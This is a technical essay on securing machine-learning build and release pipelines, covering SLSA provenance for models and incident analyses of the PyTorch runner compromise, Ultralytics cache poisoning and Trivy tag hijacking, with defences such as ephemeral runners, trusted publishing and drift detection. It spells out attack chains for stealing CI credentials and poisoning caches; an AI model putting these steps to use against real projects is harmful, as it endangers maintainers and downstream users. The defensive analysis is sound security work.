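Google was checking the provenance of code at deployment long before SLSA existed. Borg runs programs across Google's data centres, and Binary Authorization for Borg controls which programs may start. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, its policies require that several people reviewed the code, that an approved and hardened system built it, and that a tamper-evident record identifies all the source code. They also prevent anyone from changing a job's configuration alone.

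Google introduced these checks in small steps, and its build service signs provenance by default, so engineers didn't have to change how they worked. It published the approach as SLSA in 2021 and gave the project to OpenSSF soon afterwards. SLSA's levels reflect the gradual rollout. Google runs both the build service and the servers that check its records. An outside company has a harder task because it depends on other organizations' systems, which for the example team include GitHub, Hugging Face and its partners' systems.

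In October 2023 Google proposed applying SLSA to models and argued that this needed no special extensions. The proposal treated a training run as a build and the training data as a dependency. With provenance, users could spot a model trained on bad data, and developers could quickly identify which models to retrain after a flaw was found in a training framework. Google also released experimental provenance tools for smaller models.

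Chaudhuri and colleagues were more cautious six months later. Google was adopting SLSA's format for its own models and tying each one to the account that trained it, so an insider couldn't replace the weights unnoticed. But they called the higher levels "particularly challenging" for models. They also listed basic questions the industry had not settled, such as whether to sign datasets and whether model hubs should check provenance.

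Model signing, one of the two parts of the 2023 proposal, is now in regular use, at NVIDIA for example, but SLSA 1.2 has no track for models or datasets. A SLSA working draft lists a Dependency track, which might eventually cover datasets and base weights. For now the example team can use the general format, as in the record above, but would probably have to build the training service itself.

### Signing from outside the user's steps

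The key requirement for such a service is that the steps an engineer writes can't produce or sign the record. *ARGO-SLSA* (Thariq and Ekanayake, 2025) shows one way to meet it in Argo Workflows, an engine that runs multi-step jobs on Kubernetes and had no built-in support for provenance. Machine-learning teams often use Argo, sometimes without knowing it, because Kubeflow Pipelines runs on it.

Their solution is a controller, a separate program that watches the cluster. It works as follows.

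1. An engineer adds a label to a workflow to switch the feature on.
2. Argo runs each step in its own container, as usual.
3. The controller reads from the finished steps which artifacts they produced.
4. It signs each artifact through Sigstore under its own identity and attaches the provenance.
5. If the artifact is a container image, it also generates a list of the image's components and a report of known vulnerabilities.

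Users verify the image against the controller's identity, and the steps never need a signing key. The controller stores its progress in annotations on each workflow, so it doesn't interfere with Argo and can resume after a crash.

Thariq and Ekanayake tested the controller on a small cluster with workflows they started by hand, and ran automated tests of its code. Their demonstration builds a container image, not a model, and they claim no Build level for it. They rate Tekton Chains, a similar tool for another engine, at Level 2. A controller that signs from outside the workflow doesn't isolate the steps from one another, which Level 3 requires. It also relies on the steps to report their own outputs. Dhandapani points out that the design assumes the pipeline is correctly configured and not already compromised.

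### What fits models badly

Data is the most awkward input to record. A provenance record could give only a dataset's address, but the contents at that address can change. A digest of the whole dataset reveals any change, but saving the same examples in a different file layout also changes the digest. Google considered Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets, as a way to standardize the layout before hashing. A record could also include a digest for every example, so that people can later check whether a particular text was in the training set. With SHA-256, that takes 32 bytes per example, or 160 kilobytes for 5,000 support conversations and 320 gigabytes for ten billion documents.

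Even at Level 3, SLSA requires only a "best effort" at listing dependencies, so the record might omit extra data that a training script downloads during the run. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to catch such inputs. Data-loading libraries can log what they read, but they miss anything the job reads another way. Storage systems can log every file access, but it is hard to relate those logs to particular datasets. The most thorough way is to run the job in a sandbox that blocks undeclared inputs, but the organization must then make all its teams use the sandbox. In 2024 Google was exploring the use of its storage logs.

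Long training jobs conflict with the isolation rules. Level 3 lets only declared parameters influence a run, so a job can't load new code or data partway through unless the provenance records it. If the example job crashes after a day, it resumes from the last checkpoint, which another job on a shared cluster may be able to overwrite. Google's signing library can sign checkpoints during training to guard against this, but in 2024 the feature was off by default because signing huge files slows the job.

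Engineers also like to log in to the machines running their jobs to see why a run is going badly. SLSA's threat list includes this kind of access as an attack route that a platform must close by Level 2, because a project's owner could use it to alter a build in progress. A company that wanted Level 2 for its models would have to take away a debugging tool that many researchers rely on.

In 2023, Google advised using existing build services, such as GitHub Actions, for models that don't need accelerators, the specialized chips used in training. Large models do need them, and so does the example team, whose GitHub workflow can only submit the job to the cluster and wait. Under SLSA's guidance for machines that a company supplies itself, the requirements apply to whichever system generates the provenance, or to both systems if both contribute. If GitHub signed a record for the finished checkpoint,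 the record would show that a GitHub workflow had handled the file, but not what happened during the two days on the cluster.

Non-reproducible results are a smaller obstacle, because SLSA doesn't require reproducible builds. It accepts independent rebuilding as one way to meet the Build requirements, but most models can't use that option, so their users have only the trainer's own record. Replaying training step by step, as Gensyn demonstrated, could add a second source of evidence.

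### What adopters found hard

Ordinary software teams also struggle with SLSA. According to Dhandapani's summary, Tamanna and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 GitHub issues and community discussions about implementing the framework, and found that the main difficulties were missing tool support, ambiguous specifications and organizations that were slow to change.

Some of the confusion comes from changes to SLSA. Its first draft had four levels in a single sequence, and the fourth required reproducible builds with no access to undeclared inputs. Version 1.0 dropped that level and deferred the source-code requirements, which returned in version 1.2 as a separate track. Dhandapani's 2025 paper still uses the four-level scheme. A supplier who claims "SLSA 3" therefore needs to say which version and track it means.

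The study probably understates the problem of slow organizations, since people who file GitHub issues about SLSA have at least started to use it.

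## Persistent build machines at PyTorch (2023)

SLSA Level 3 requires a platform to stop one run from influencing another. In the summer of 2023, some of PyTorch's build machines ran jobs from outsiders and from the project itself one after another, without being cleaned in between. The security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan exploited this, starting with a typo fix and eventually obtaining credentials for PyTorch's releases. They reported the problem that August to Meta, the company that created PyTorch, and published their account in January 2024. PyTorch has since tightened its release process, so the account does not describe its current setup.

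### From a typo to the release credentials

On GitHub, anyone can copy a public repository, change the copy and open a pull request, which asks the project to accept the change. Projects often test a pull request before anyone reads it closely. The workflow files that define the tests are part of the repository, so a stranger can change them and choose the commands that the project's runner executes.

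GitHub's safeguard is to require a maintainer's approval for test runs, but by default this applied only to people who had never contributed before, and PyTorch appears to have kept that default. The researchers fixed a typo in a documentation file. After PyTorch accepted the fix, the tests for their next pull request ran without approval.

The job ran on self-hosted runners, which are machines that a project manages itself instead of using GitHub's. DevClass, a trade publication, noted that this went against best practice for a public repository. The job started a background program that kept running after the job ended and let the researchers control the machine remotely. On one machine, apparently a server with AMD GPUs, they had full administrator rights.

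GitHub gives every job a token for working with the repository. The researchers then waited for a trusted job to run on the machine and copied its token, which could write to the repository. The token expired when the job ended, but PyTorch started more than ten workflows an hour, so they could always take another. They deleted the logs of their own runs and added Stawinski's name to the title of the latest release on GitHub to show that they could have uploaded malicious files to it.

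The workflow that used the most valuable credentials ran on a GitHub-hosted machine, so those credentials never passed through this one. But the stolen token let the researchers start that workflow with their own code in it. They obtained two long-lived GitHub tokens and, by a similar route, keys to PyTorch's storage on Amazon's cloud. The tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories, with administrator rights over several. The Amazon keys gave write access to the storage that held PyTorch's releases, though the researchers weren't sure which download sites used it.

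PyTorch also required a review before any change reached its main branch. The researchers believed, but did not test, that they could satisfy this rule with robot accounts alone, using one to propose a change, another to approve it and a third to merge it.

GitHub had made a similar mistake. Khan (2023), in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, describes getting into the system GitHub used to build disk images for its own runners. Even a brand-new machine is compromised if its image contains malicious code, and Khan thought an attacker could very probably have put such code into all of the images. GitHub paid a $20,000 reward for the report.

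Meta paid the researchers $5,000, plus 10% because the payment was late. In October it told them that it considered the problem mitigated, which they disputed. Earlier in 2023, Meta had paid $10,000 to another researcher, Marcus Young, who had broken into a single PyTorch runner.

### How an ephemeral runner works

An ephemeral runner removes the waiting stage of this attack. The usual sequence is:

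1. A job joins the queue, and a controller outside the job notices it.
2. The controller creates a virtual machine or container from a fixed image.
3. The new machine registers with GitHub to accept one job.
4. It fetches the code, runs the job and uploads the outputs to storage elsewhere.
5. The controller destroys the machine and its disk.

The last step removes any program the job leaves behind. In the PyTorch case, the researchers could still have run their code, but no trusted job would have run on the same machine afterwards. They would have had only their own pull request's token, which GitHub normally makes read-only when the request comes from an outsider's fork.

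The protection depends on destroying everything the job could write to. VEXXHOST, a cloud provider, warns that a surviving host, disk volume, credential or cache can carry something from one job to the next. Containers isolate jobs less well than virtual machines because they share the host's operating system kernel, so a job that breaks out of its container can reach the host. VEXXHOST also notes that an ephemeral build can still download packages from the internet, so a fresh machine may fetch the same malicious package every time.

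### What a clean machine costs

Uriegas made PyTorch's Linux GPU machines persistent in about 2021 because the project was running short of them. In the settings change, *Set linux gpu instances to be non-ephemeral*, Uriegas acknowledged that reusing the machines would preserve capacity "at the expense of 'unclean' nodes". Uriegas later made the ordinary Linux machines persistent too, because creating a new one for every job exhausted Amazon's and GitHub's request limits and lengthened the queues. These changes covered machines rented from Amazon, so the AMD server may have been persistent for other reasons.

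How much a clean start adds to the cost of a job depends mostly on the job's length. Suppose an eight-GPU server costs $30 an hour and takes ten minutes to start, download its container image and fill its caches, so each clean start costs $5. This adds about 0.3% to the $1,440 cost of the example team's two-day training job, but it doubles the cost of a ten-minute test. A project like PyTorch runs short tests all day.

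| | GitHub-hosted | Persistent self-hosted | Ephemeral self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| State after a job | GitHub discards the machine | Files and programs remain | The controller discards the machine or container |
| GPUs | None on the standard machines | Any the project can buy or rent | Any the project can buy or rent |
| Large caches | Must be downloaded for each job | Already on the disk | Must be downloaded or attached for each job |
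| Main cost | Slow machines for heavy work | Idle time and cleaning | Start-up time and a controller to maintain |
| Who secures it | GitHub | The project | The project |

Many projects use both GitHub's runners and their own. LLVM, a widely used compiler project, describes GitHub's runners as free but not very powerful and its own as powerful but expensive, so it runs light checks such as code formatting on GitHub's and heavy tests on its own. Apache Airflow, which makes software for scheduling data jobs, has proposed also sorting jobs by trust, with trusted jobs running in single-use containers on Amazon and untrusted ones on GitHub's machines. Sorting by trust seems better for a public project, because GitHub then bears the risk of running strangers' code.

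The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security nonprofit, advises against using self-hosted runners on public repositories. For projects that use them anyway, it recommends ephemeral runners and manual approval for every outside contributor. The example team's repository is private, so strangers can't submit jobs to it, but an employee or a malicious package can still leave something behind on the GPU cluster.

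### PyTorch's runners now

PyTorch did not make every machine ephemeral in response. Its *Document CI/CD security philosophy* (CI/CD means automated building, testing and release) accepts that some test machines run unrelated pull requests one after another, and therefore treats those machines as untrustworthy. The project keeps important credentials out of GitHub's repository secrets, and nobody should publish files from ordinary test runs.

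Releases follow stricter rules. Every release build and upload runs on a machine rented for that job, and builds don't use shared caches, which makes them much slower. Upload jobs run only from protected branches. The credentials for PyPI and PyTorch's own download site are kept out of GitHub's secret storage, so a person has to do the last step by hand. PyTorch also stopped putting program files on its GitHub release page, because anyone with write access to the repository can overwrite them there.

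Maintainers must approve test runs for people who aren't members of the project, but PyTorch readily gives regular contributors write access to reduce the number of approvals. A patient attacker could earn that access by doing useful work. Branch protection and the merge robot, which checks that the right people have reviewed a change, would then be the main barriers between the attacker and the released code.

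These rules were still in force in PyTorch's *Security Policy* as shipped with version 2.6.0 in early 2025, but the machines are changing. PyTorch has run its tests on Amazon virtual machines that a program adds and removes to match demand. The PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Multi-Cloud CI Working Group* has built a prototype that can use several clouds. It uses Actions Runner Controller (ARC), open-source software that runs GitHub jobs on Kubernetes. According to the GPU cloud company CoreWeave, ARC creates ephemeral runners on demand.

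By May 2026, PyTorch's *migrate-workflow-ec2-to-osdc* gave engineers step-by-step instructions for moving test jobs from the Amazon machines to ARC. Each job can run on either, and a setting selects which, so some tests may well still run on persistent machines. One of the guide's examples runs on the only server PyTorch owns with NVIDIA B200 chips. A controller can create a new container there for each job, but the server stays the same. Muse (2025) warns in *Deploying Actions Runner Controller* that securing such a cluster takes expert knowledge and is the user's responsibility.

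Smaller machine-learning projects are also moving their releases to ephemeral machines. In February 2026 FlashInfer, a library that speeds up language models on GPUs, moved its release jobs off always-on Amazon machines (yongwww, 2026, *migrate release workflows to ci-infra runners*).

### Giving each job less to steal

An ephemeral runner still holds credentials while it works, so the next defence is to give it as few as possible. GitHub lets a workflow make its token read-only by default and grant more access to particular jobs. PyPI recommends granting permissions job by job so that fewer jobs hold a powerful token. If the trusted job on PyTorch's AMD server had held a read-only token, the researchers couldn't have used it to change the release page or start other workflows.

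The example team could divide its five credentials like this:

| Job | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Fetch data | Read the approved conversations |
| Train | Submit one kind of job to the cluster |
| Evaluate and convert | Read the checkpoint |
| Publish | Write one image to the container registry and one model to Hugging Face |
| Deploy | Change the version that the servers run |

Converting and uploading have to be separate jobs. Steps within one GitHub job share a machine, so a malicious package in the convert step could otherwise read the upload credential. The team could also split publishing into two jobs, one for each destination.

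GitHub can restrict a credential to an "environment", a named configuration with conditions such as a protected branch or a reviewer's approval. The workflow that exposed PyTorch's credentials ran on a branch the researchers had created. If an environment had limited those credentials to protected branches, GitHub would have withheld them.

Storing no credential is better still. GitHub recommends that workflows use identity tokens to sign in to cloud services. The job presents its token, and the cloud service checks which repository and branch it comes from and issues a temporary credential. The repository then holds no password to steal, and a temporary credential copied from a log soon stops working. PyTorch gives outside projects this kind of access when they report their test results to it.

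### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing applies the same idea to package registries. On PyPI it works as follows.

1. The maintainer registers the repository and workflow file that may publish the package, and optionally an environment.
2. At release time, the publishing job asks GitHub for an identity token.
3. PyPI checks GitHub's signature on the token and compares its contents with the registration.
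4. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token that works for 15 minutes.
5. The job uploads the package.

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, a few months before the PyTorch attack, and npm made it generally available in July 2025. Scientific Python's release standard, *SPEC 8*, recommends it over long-lived tokens, which attackers can steal and maintainers must remember to replace. According to Nesbitt, npm accepts trusted publishing only from cloud-hosted runners, so a project can't use it to publish there from its own persistent machine.

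Hugging Face's Diffusers library for image-generating models switched to trusted publishing in March, when sayakpaul (2026) replaced its stored PyPI password and set up an environment in which one of three maintainers must approve each release. At PyTorch, the staff who promote a release need their own access to Amazon, PyPI and the Conda registry. That keeps the credentials away from the runners, but attackers can also target the laptops and accounts of the staff who hold them.

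None of this stops a malicious package in the publishing job from stealing the job's credentials and using them while they are valid, and fifteen minutes is enough time to upload a package. Attackers used an identity token this way at TanStack, a JavaScript project, in 2026.

Attackers didn't need to steal anything to exploit the npm flaw disclosed in October 2026, which let strangers publish under abandoned repository names. They could use their own clean runner, as long as the workflow file had the expected name. Help Net Security reported that researchers at Bloom Security counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. GitHub retires some repository names when an owner renames or deletes an account, but only if the repository was cloned more than 100 times in the preceding week.

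Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced a change on October 2. A new trusted-publishing registration now expires after 48 hours unless someone publishes with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent ID. GitHub hasn't said whether it did the same for registrations already used to publish. Maintainers can protect themselves by deleting a registration before they delete the repository, and by checking that every registered name still leads to a repository they control. Bloom says npm's trusted publishing for GitLab has the same weakness.

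## A poisoned build cache at Ultralytics (2024)

A job on a new machine can still inherit files from earlier jobs if it downloads them from a shared cache. In December 2024 an attacker used such a cache to put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, a Python library that runs the YOLO models for finding and labeling objects in images. The security firm ReversingLabs put the library's downloads from PyPI at about 60 million.

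### Two attacks in four days

The attacker got in through a workflow that formatted proposed changes. Anyone could start it by opening a pull request, but it ran with the main repository's privileges and inserted the name of the contributor's branch into a command. On December 4, an account called openimbot opened two pull requests from branches whose names contained commands, and the runner executed them. Adnan Khan, one of the researchers who had broken into PyTorch, had reported this flaw to Ultralytics on August 14. The company fixed it the same day but reintroduced it ten days later, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

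The commands stole the secrets the workflow could access, including the run's GitHub token, a token for the project's bot account, a token for the build cache and an old PyPI upload token. William Woodruff of the security firm Trail of Bits, whose analysis PyPI relied on, lists them in a conference talk, *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (2025).

The attacker used the cache token to plant altered files in the cache. The bot account, which Woodruff presumes the attacker was operating, then started a release. The attacker also removed a condition that had allowed only the chief executive, Glenn Jocher, to publish. Mandatory review of workflow changes might have stopped that edit if the rule had also covered the bot. The release workflow restored the poisoned cache, built the package and used trusted publishing to upload it to PyPI as version 8.3.41.

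The new version ran the miner whenever someone created a YOLO model. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) records that the malicious code was only in the files on PyPI, so reading the project's source would not have revealed it. About three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was taken down, Jocher started the release of 8.3.42, meant as the safe replacement. It contained the same miner, probably because the workflow had restored the same cache. A clean version, 8.3.43, followed later that day.

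On December 7 the attacker used the old token to upload two more malicious versions straight to PyPI. Ultralytics had apparently kept the token from before it adopted trusted publishing, and had not revoked it after the first attack. Version 8.3.45 sent the attacker each victim's environment variables, which often include passwords and access tokens. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, examined the web page that collected them. The first 100 requests from Linux machines arrived within two minutes of the release. They came from 50 machines, 44 of which were GitHub Actions runs, so most of the earliest victims were other projects' pipelines. Version 8.3.46, released 45 minutes after 8.3.45, went back to mining.

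| Version | Published (UTC) | First public sign of trouble | Removed (UTC) | Time on PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | December 4, 20:51 | A blocked Google Colab account, 23:46 | December 5, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min |
| 8.3.42 | December 5, 12:47 | No separate report in Snyk's timeline | December 5, 13:47 | 1 h |
| 8.3.45 | December 7, 01:41 | Khan's warning, 04:00 | December 7, 10:08 | 8 h 27 min |
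| 8.3.46 | December 7, 02:27 | Khan's warning, 04:00 | December 7, 10:09 | 7 h 42 min |

None of the project's own controls raised the alarm. About three hours after the first release, Google Colab, a service for running Python on Google's machines, blocked a user for mining. Nearly six hours after that, a developer reported that the package on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub, which was in effect manual drift detection. Other users complained of processors running at 100%. Removal took almost four more hours. On December 7, Khan identified both new versions by 04:00, but they stayed available for another six hours.

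Woodruff called it very lucky that the attacker had done something "relatively harmless and noisy". A miner uses so much computing power that its victims notice. If 8.3.41 had only copied passwords, it might have stayed up far longer.

### Why the release workflow accepted the files

One run saves a folder to the cache under a name, called a key, and later runs use that key to retrieve the folder. A typical key combines the operating system with a digest of the file that lists the project's dependencies, for example "Linux-pip-4c1e…". When the list changes, the key changes too, and the next run starts a fresh cache.

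The digest in the key is computed from the list, not the cached files, so anyone who can save a folder under the expected key can put anything in it and the key will still match. GitHub's *cache action usage* warns that cache contents are "not signed or verified". Cache poisoning is possible wherever a less trusted run can write to a store that a more trusted run reads without checking.

GitHub tries to prevent this by separating caches by branch. A run can restore caches from its own branch or from the main branch, and an ordinary test of a pull request saves its cache where only reruns of the same pull request can restore it. But the formatting workflow at Ultralytics used the "pull_request_target" trigger, which runs workflows in the context of the main branch. Projects use this trigger for chores that need permission to change something, such as labelling pull requests. It is safe only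 if the workflow never executes anything an outsider supplied.

At the time, the runner determined which branch a cache belonged to and GitHub's servers did not verify this, so a run on one branch could overwrite another branch's cache. The token for saving caches also worked for six hours, even after GitHub had destroyed the machine that received it. An attacker could therefore keep writing to the cache from somewhere else, which makes a clean runner much less useful.

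All this was public seven months before the attack. Khan (2024), in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, showed how to poison the cache of Angular, Google's web framework, and reach the keys for deploying its website. He also warned that a poisoned build would still come with valid signed provenance, even at SLSA Level 3. (Such a build doesn't truly meet Level 3, which requires separate caches.)

In June 2026, GitHub closed the main route by making the shared cache read-only for runs that an outsider can start in the main branch's context (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This would have stopped the formatting workflow from writing to the cache, but it might not have protected Ultralytics. Runs triggered by a code push can still write to the cache, and the attacker seems to have had the bot's token for pushing code. A malicious package that a trusted run installs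 can also write to the cache.

A second GitHub change that month was less suited to this case. GitHub's standard step for downloading code now refuses an outsider's code in "pull_request_target" runs, but a workflow can still fetch and run such code with its own commands (GitHub, 2026). The flaw at Ultralytics was in one of the workflow's own commands.

Just before these changes, Nesbitt (2026), in *github actions security in python packages*, scanned the workflows of about 152,000 repositories behind PyPI packages. About 15,000 repositories had a privileged job that restored a cache a less privileged job might be able to write to, and 1,348 of those also had a risky trigger like the one at Ultralytics. These counts are upper bounds because the scanner, Woodruff's zizmor, reads only the workflow files and can't detect protective settings elsewhere.

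### What the signed records contributed

PyPI began accepting attestations only a month before the attack. By December 10, about 9% of its 360 most-downloaded packages had them. Ultralytics was an early user because it combined trusted publishing with the standard publishing step for Python projects, which produces the attestations.

Investigators used attestations to work out where each pair of releases had come from. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had valid attestations, and matching entries in Sigstore's public log showed that the project's own workflow had published them. That ruled out a stolen upload token. The malicious code wasn't in the repository, so it must have been added during the build. The records also gave the exact commit and a signed time, which supported the theory that the attacker had poisoned the cache. Versions 8.3.45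 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and matched no repository activity, which suggested that the attacker had used an upload token.

The records also help correct later accounts. PyPI and Woodruff both found that the workflow uploaded the first two versions using trusted publishing, whereas Nesbitt says it used a stored token.

In the company's security advisory, Jocher described "a sophisticated supply chain attack that bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff replied that nothing had been bypassed, since the workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them. He also disputed that the attack was sophisticated. The attacker had used a ready-made script, and security researchers had documented this type of entry point since at least 2021. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports both sides of the exchange. PyPI later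 wrote that the attacker had not exploited a security flaw in PyPI.

The public log supports Woodruff, although he had a reason to defend PyPI's attestations because his employer helped to build them. An attestation on PyPI records which repository and workflow published a file, and the record for 8.3.41 was accurate. Jocher's complaint makes more sense as a description of what users experienced, since signing did not protect them.

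Khan points out that users couldn't have found the problem by looking further into the provenance either. The provenance leads to the workflow file, where a careful user might spot a risky third-party step, but users can't inspect what was in the cache during the build.

An installer that had recorded attestations for earlier versions could have refused the December 7 releases, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, because they had none. PyPI expected tools to start making such comparisons, but nearly two years later Nesbitt's survey of registries found no client that checked attestations by default.

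### Keeping steps apart

Steps in a GitHub job share a machine, so a project that wants to isolate them has to put them in separate jobs and make sure those jobs don't share a cache or credential. Each of the four rules that follow would have affected a different part of the Ultralytics attack.

- Keep untrusted jobs away from release jobs. GitHub's ordinary pull-request trigger gives an outsider's code a read-only token and no secrets. If the formatting workflow had used it, the attacker would have had nothing to steal and no way into the main branch's cache.
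- Build and publish in separate jobs. The build job hands over a finished package, and the publish job only uploads it. This protects the upload credential from malicious code in the build. It would not have kept the miner off PyPI, because the publish job would have uploaded the poisoned package.
- Use no shared writable cache in release builds. The build then has to download or compile everything again, which takes longer, but the files planted in the cache would never have reached 8.3.41.
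- Give each job its own identity. A job that formats code doesn't need permission to upload to PyPI. Without the old token, the attacker could not have published 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 in the same way.

Ultralytics adopted two of these rules within days. The release notes for version 8.3.48, reposted in NewReleases' *pypi ultralytics 8.3.48*, describe splitting the publishing workflow into check, build, publish and notify stages and installing packages without a cache.

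Other projects can easily have the same problem with leftover tokens, because adopting trusted publishing doesn't cancel a project's old ones. PyPI allows both at once, since some platforms don't support trusted publishing. Gooding (2024), in *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, reports that after the attack PyPI's developers discussed revoking tokens that go unused while a project keeps releasing through trusted publishing. Maintainers can delete such tokens without waiting for PyPI.

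### The example pipeline on a Kubernetes cluster

Suppose the example team moves its fine-tuning pipeline to a Kubernetes cluster, with each step in its own container. For simplicity, all steps share a storage volume, a disk that several containers can open at once. They also run under the same service account, the identity that determines what a program may do in the cluster. The train step saves its checkpoint to the volume, and the evaluate step loads it from there.

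The containers look separate, but the volume works like the cache at Ultralytics, and the shared account works like a secret that every job can read. If a malicious package captured one step, the consequences would be roughly these:

| Captured step | With one volume and one account | With separate storage and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Can change any file at any stage and use the upload credentials | Can supply bad data or weights, which a check against recorded digests would catch |
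| Train | The same | Can plant a backdoor in the checkpoint |
| Evaluate | The same, including swapping the checkpoint after it has passed | Can report a false score |
| Convert | The same | Can alter the weights while converting them |
| Publish | The same | Can publish a different model |

To get the right-hand column, the team gives each step an output folder that only that step can write to, and lets only the publish step's account obtain upload credentials. The program that runs the workflow records a digest of each output as soon as the step finishes, in a place the steps can't edit. The next step copies the file to its own private disk and checks the copy against the digest, so no other step can swap the file after the check.

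The team can keep caching the base weights and the packages in a lockfile. It recorded their digests in advance, so a step can take them from a shared store and reject any file that doesn't match. Files that the pipeline computes itself, such as compiled code or tokenized conversations, have no such digest, because their correct contents aren't known until they are computed. Release runs should recompute these files. For 5,000 support conversations this takes minutes at most, which is little compared with a two-day training job.

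Isolation can't prevent a compromised step from corrupting its own output, and the team has no easy way to check the train step's output. The convert step is easier to check because it is short and usually gives the same result every time. The team can run it on two separate machines and compare the digests. This would reveal tampering on one machine but not a malicious package installed on both.

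## Moved version tags at Trivy and the detection of drift (2026)

Isolating steps protects a pipeline only if each step runs the code its owners approved. On March 19, 2026, attackers made workflows run malicious code without changing the workflow files, by moving the version tags of a popular GitHub Action, a ready-made step that workflows can borrow from another repository. The action runs Trivy, an open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. Aqua Security maintains both.

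### How the attackers moved the tags

A workflow usually names a ready-made step by its repository and a version tag, such as 0.28.0. Each time the workflow runs, GitHub looks up which commit (saved version of the code) the tag points to, downloads it and runs it with the job's permissions. Anyone who can write to the step's repository can point the tag at a different commit. Nesbitt notes that even a rerun of last week's successful build would then run the new code, because GitHub Actions keeps no record of which commit it used. In March 2025 attackers moved the tags of another step, tj-actions, and exposed secrets from about 23,000 repositories.

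The Trivy attack began in late February, when attackers stole the access token of aqua-bot, the account that automated Trivy's releases. They did this through a Trivy workflow that ran outsiders' code under the same risky trigger as the formatting workflow at Ultralytics. BoostSecurity, which sells pipeline security tools, had spotted the vulnerable workflow the previous November. Its report *20 Days Later* (2026) says that at least 33 workflows across Aqua's repositories used the token. On February 28 the attackers made Trivy's repository private and deleted a long series of releases, according to Sharma's *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (2026).

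The maintainers disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced their credentials, but they did not revoke all the old ones at once. According to their advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), the replacement took a few days, during which an attacker with a token that still worked could have stolen the new credentials. BoostSecurity suspects instead that nobody replaced aqua-bot's token at all. Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* (2026) confirms only that some old credentials remained valid.

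At about 17:43 UTC on March 19, the attackers used their remaining access to move nearly every version tag of Trivy's action. The advisory says they moved 76 of 77 tags, while BoostSecurity and Nesbitt say 75 of 76. Aqua's post gives 76 in its timeline and 75 in its technical analysis. The accounts agree that 0.35.0, the latest version, was the only tag not moved. The attackers also replaced all seven tags of setup-trivy, a companion step that installs the scanner.

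Each malicious commit contained the newest version of the action with one script changed. The attackers copied the author, date and message of the commit that the tag had previously pointed to, so the history looked normal at a glance. The script collected passwords, cloud keys and access tokens from the runner before performing the real scan, so users saw the output they expected. The forgery left traces, such as commits dated 2021 whose parent was a commit from March 2026.

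Trivy's action remained malicious for about 12 hours. More than 10,000 workflows referred to it, according to BoostSecurity, but that figure doesn't show how many ran in that time. LiteLLM's workflow did, and the attackers used the project's stolen PyPI token to publish malicious releases.

The attackers also published a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4. They edited the release workflow so that an ephemeral runner downloaded their source code, and Trivy's pipeline then built and distributed it. On March 22, three days after the maintainers thought they had contained the attack, the attackers uploaded two more malicious images directly to Docker Hub with separately stolen credentials.

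### How drift detection works

A drift detector looks for differences between what a team approved and what is actually running or published. It works in four steps.

1. It records the approved state, using digests where it can. A Git commit's identifier is already a digest of its contents and history.
2. It observes the actual state, for example by asking GitHub which commit a tag points to now.
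3. It compares the two.
4. It alerts someone or restores the approved state.

Suppose the example team scans its container image with Trivy before publishing, and runs a separate program that checks for drift. On the evening of March 19, the program might find this (the digests are invented and shortened):

| Item | Approved | Observed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy step, tag 0.28.0 | commit 4c7e… | commit e91a… | Stop the pipeline and alert |
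| Container image on the servers | digest 6b20… | digest 6b20… | None |
| Weights on Hugging Face | digest a41f… | digest a41f… | None |
| Routing of customers' questions | All to version 7 | 10% to version 8 | Restore, then ask who changed it |

If the program had recorded only version names, the first row would have shown 0.28.0 on both sides. The last row needs no digest because the routing rule is short text that the program can compare directly.

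Machine-learning engineers also use "drift", or "model drift", to mean a change in the data a model receives, or a fall in its accuracy, after deployment. If the company launches a new product and customers start asking about it, the support model's answers may get worse even though every digest still matches. An attacker could also swap in a model that scores just as well on ordinary questions but has a backdoor. Accuracy monitoring would probably miss the swap, but a digest comparison would catch it.

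The actual state can be hard to observe. BoostSecurity found that moving a tag by force leaves no entry in GitHub Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, so a monitor that reads only that record would miss the main part of the Trivy attack. It has to check the tags directly. The Docker Hub images of March 22 would have been easier to notice because they had no matching tag or release on GitHub, which a program could have found by comparing the two lists of versions.

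### Restoring the approved state automatically

Many teams make the comparison continuously for deployed systems. They describe what should be running in version-controlled files, and a controller repeatedly compares the live system with those files, a practice called GitOps. On a Kubernetes cluster, a tool such as Argo CD can report any difference or, if the team allows it, undo the change. If someone edited the example team's routing rule by hand, the controller could restore the version that a colleague had reviewed.

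The same idea works for GitHub repository settings, such as who may move a tag. People often change these settings on a web page, which leaves no file for a colleague to review. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* recommends managing them through Otterdog, a tool that keeps a GitHub organization's settings in files. Drift detection can then compare the live settings with the approved ones in the reviewed file.

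Automatic restoration can cause problems in emergencies. If an engineer fixes a failing server by hand, the controller may undo the fix within minutes, so the team needs a way to pause it. The controller also cannot determine whether the approved files are safe. If an attacker gets a malicious change through review, the controller will deploy it and then reverse any attempt to remove it by hand.

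### Pinning and immutable tags

Pinning a step means replacing its tag in the workflow file with a commit's digest. Pinning prevents drift in that step because GitHub can't supply different contents under the same digest. Workflows that had pinned Trivy's action to a recent genuine commit ran the genuine scanner throughout the attack.

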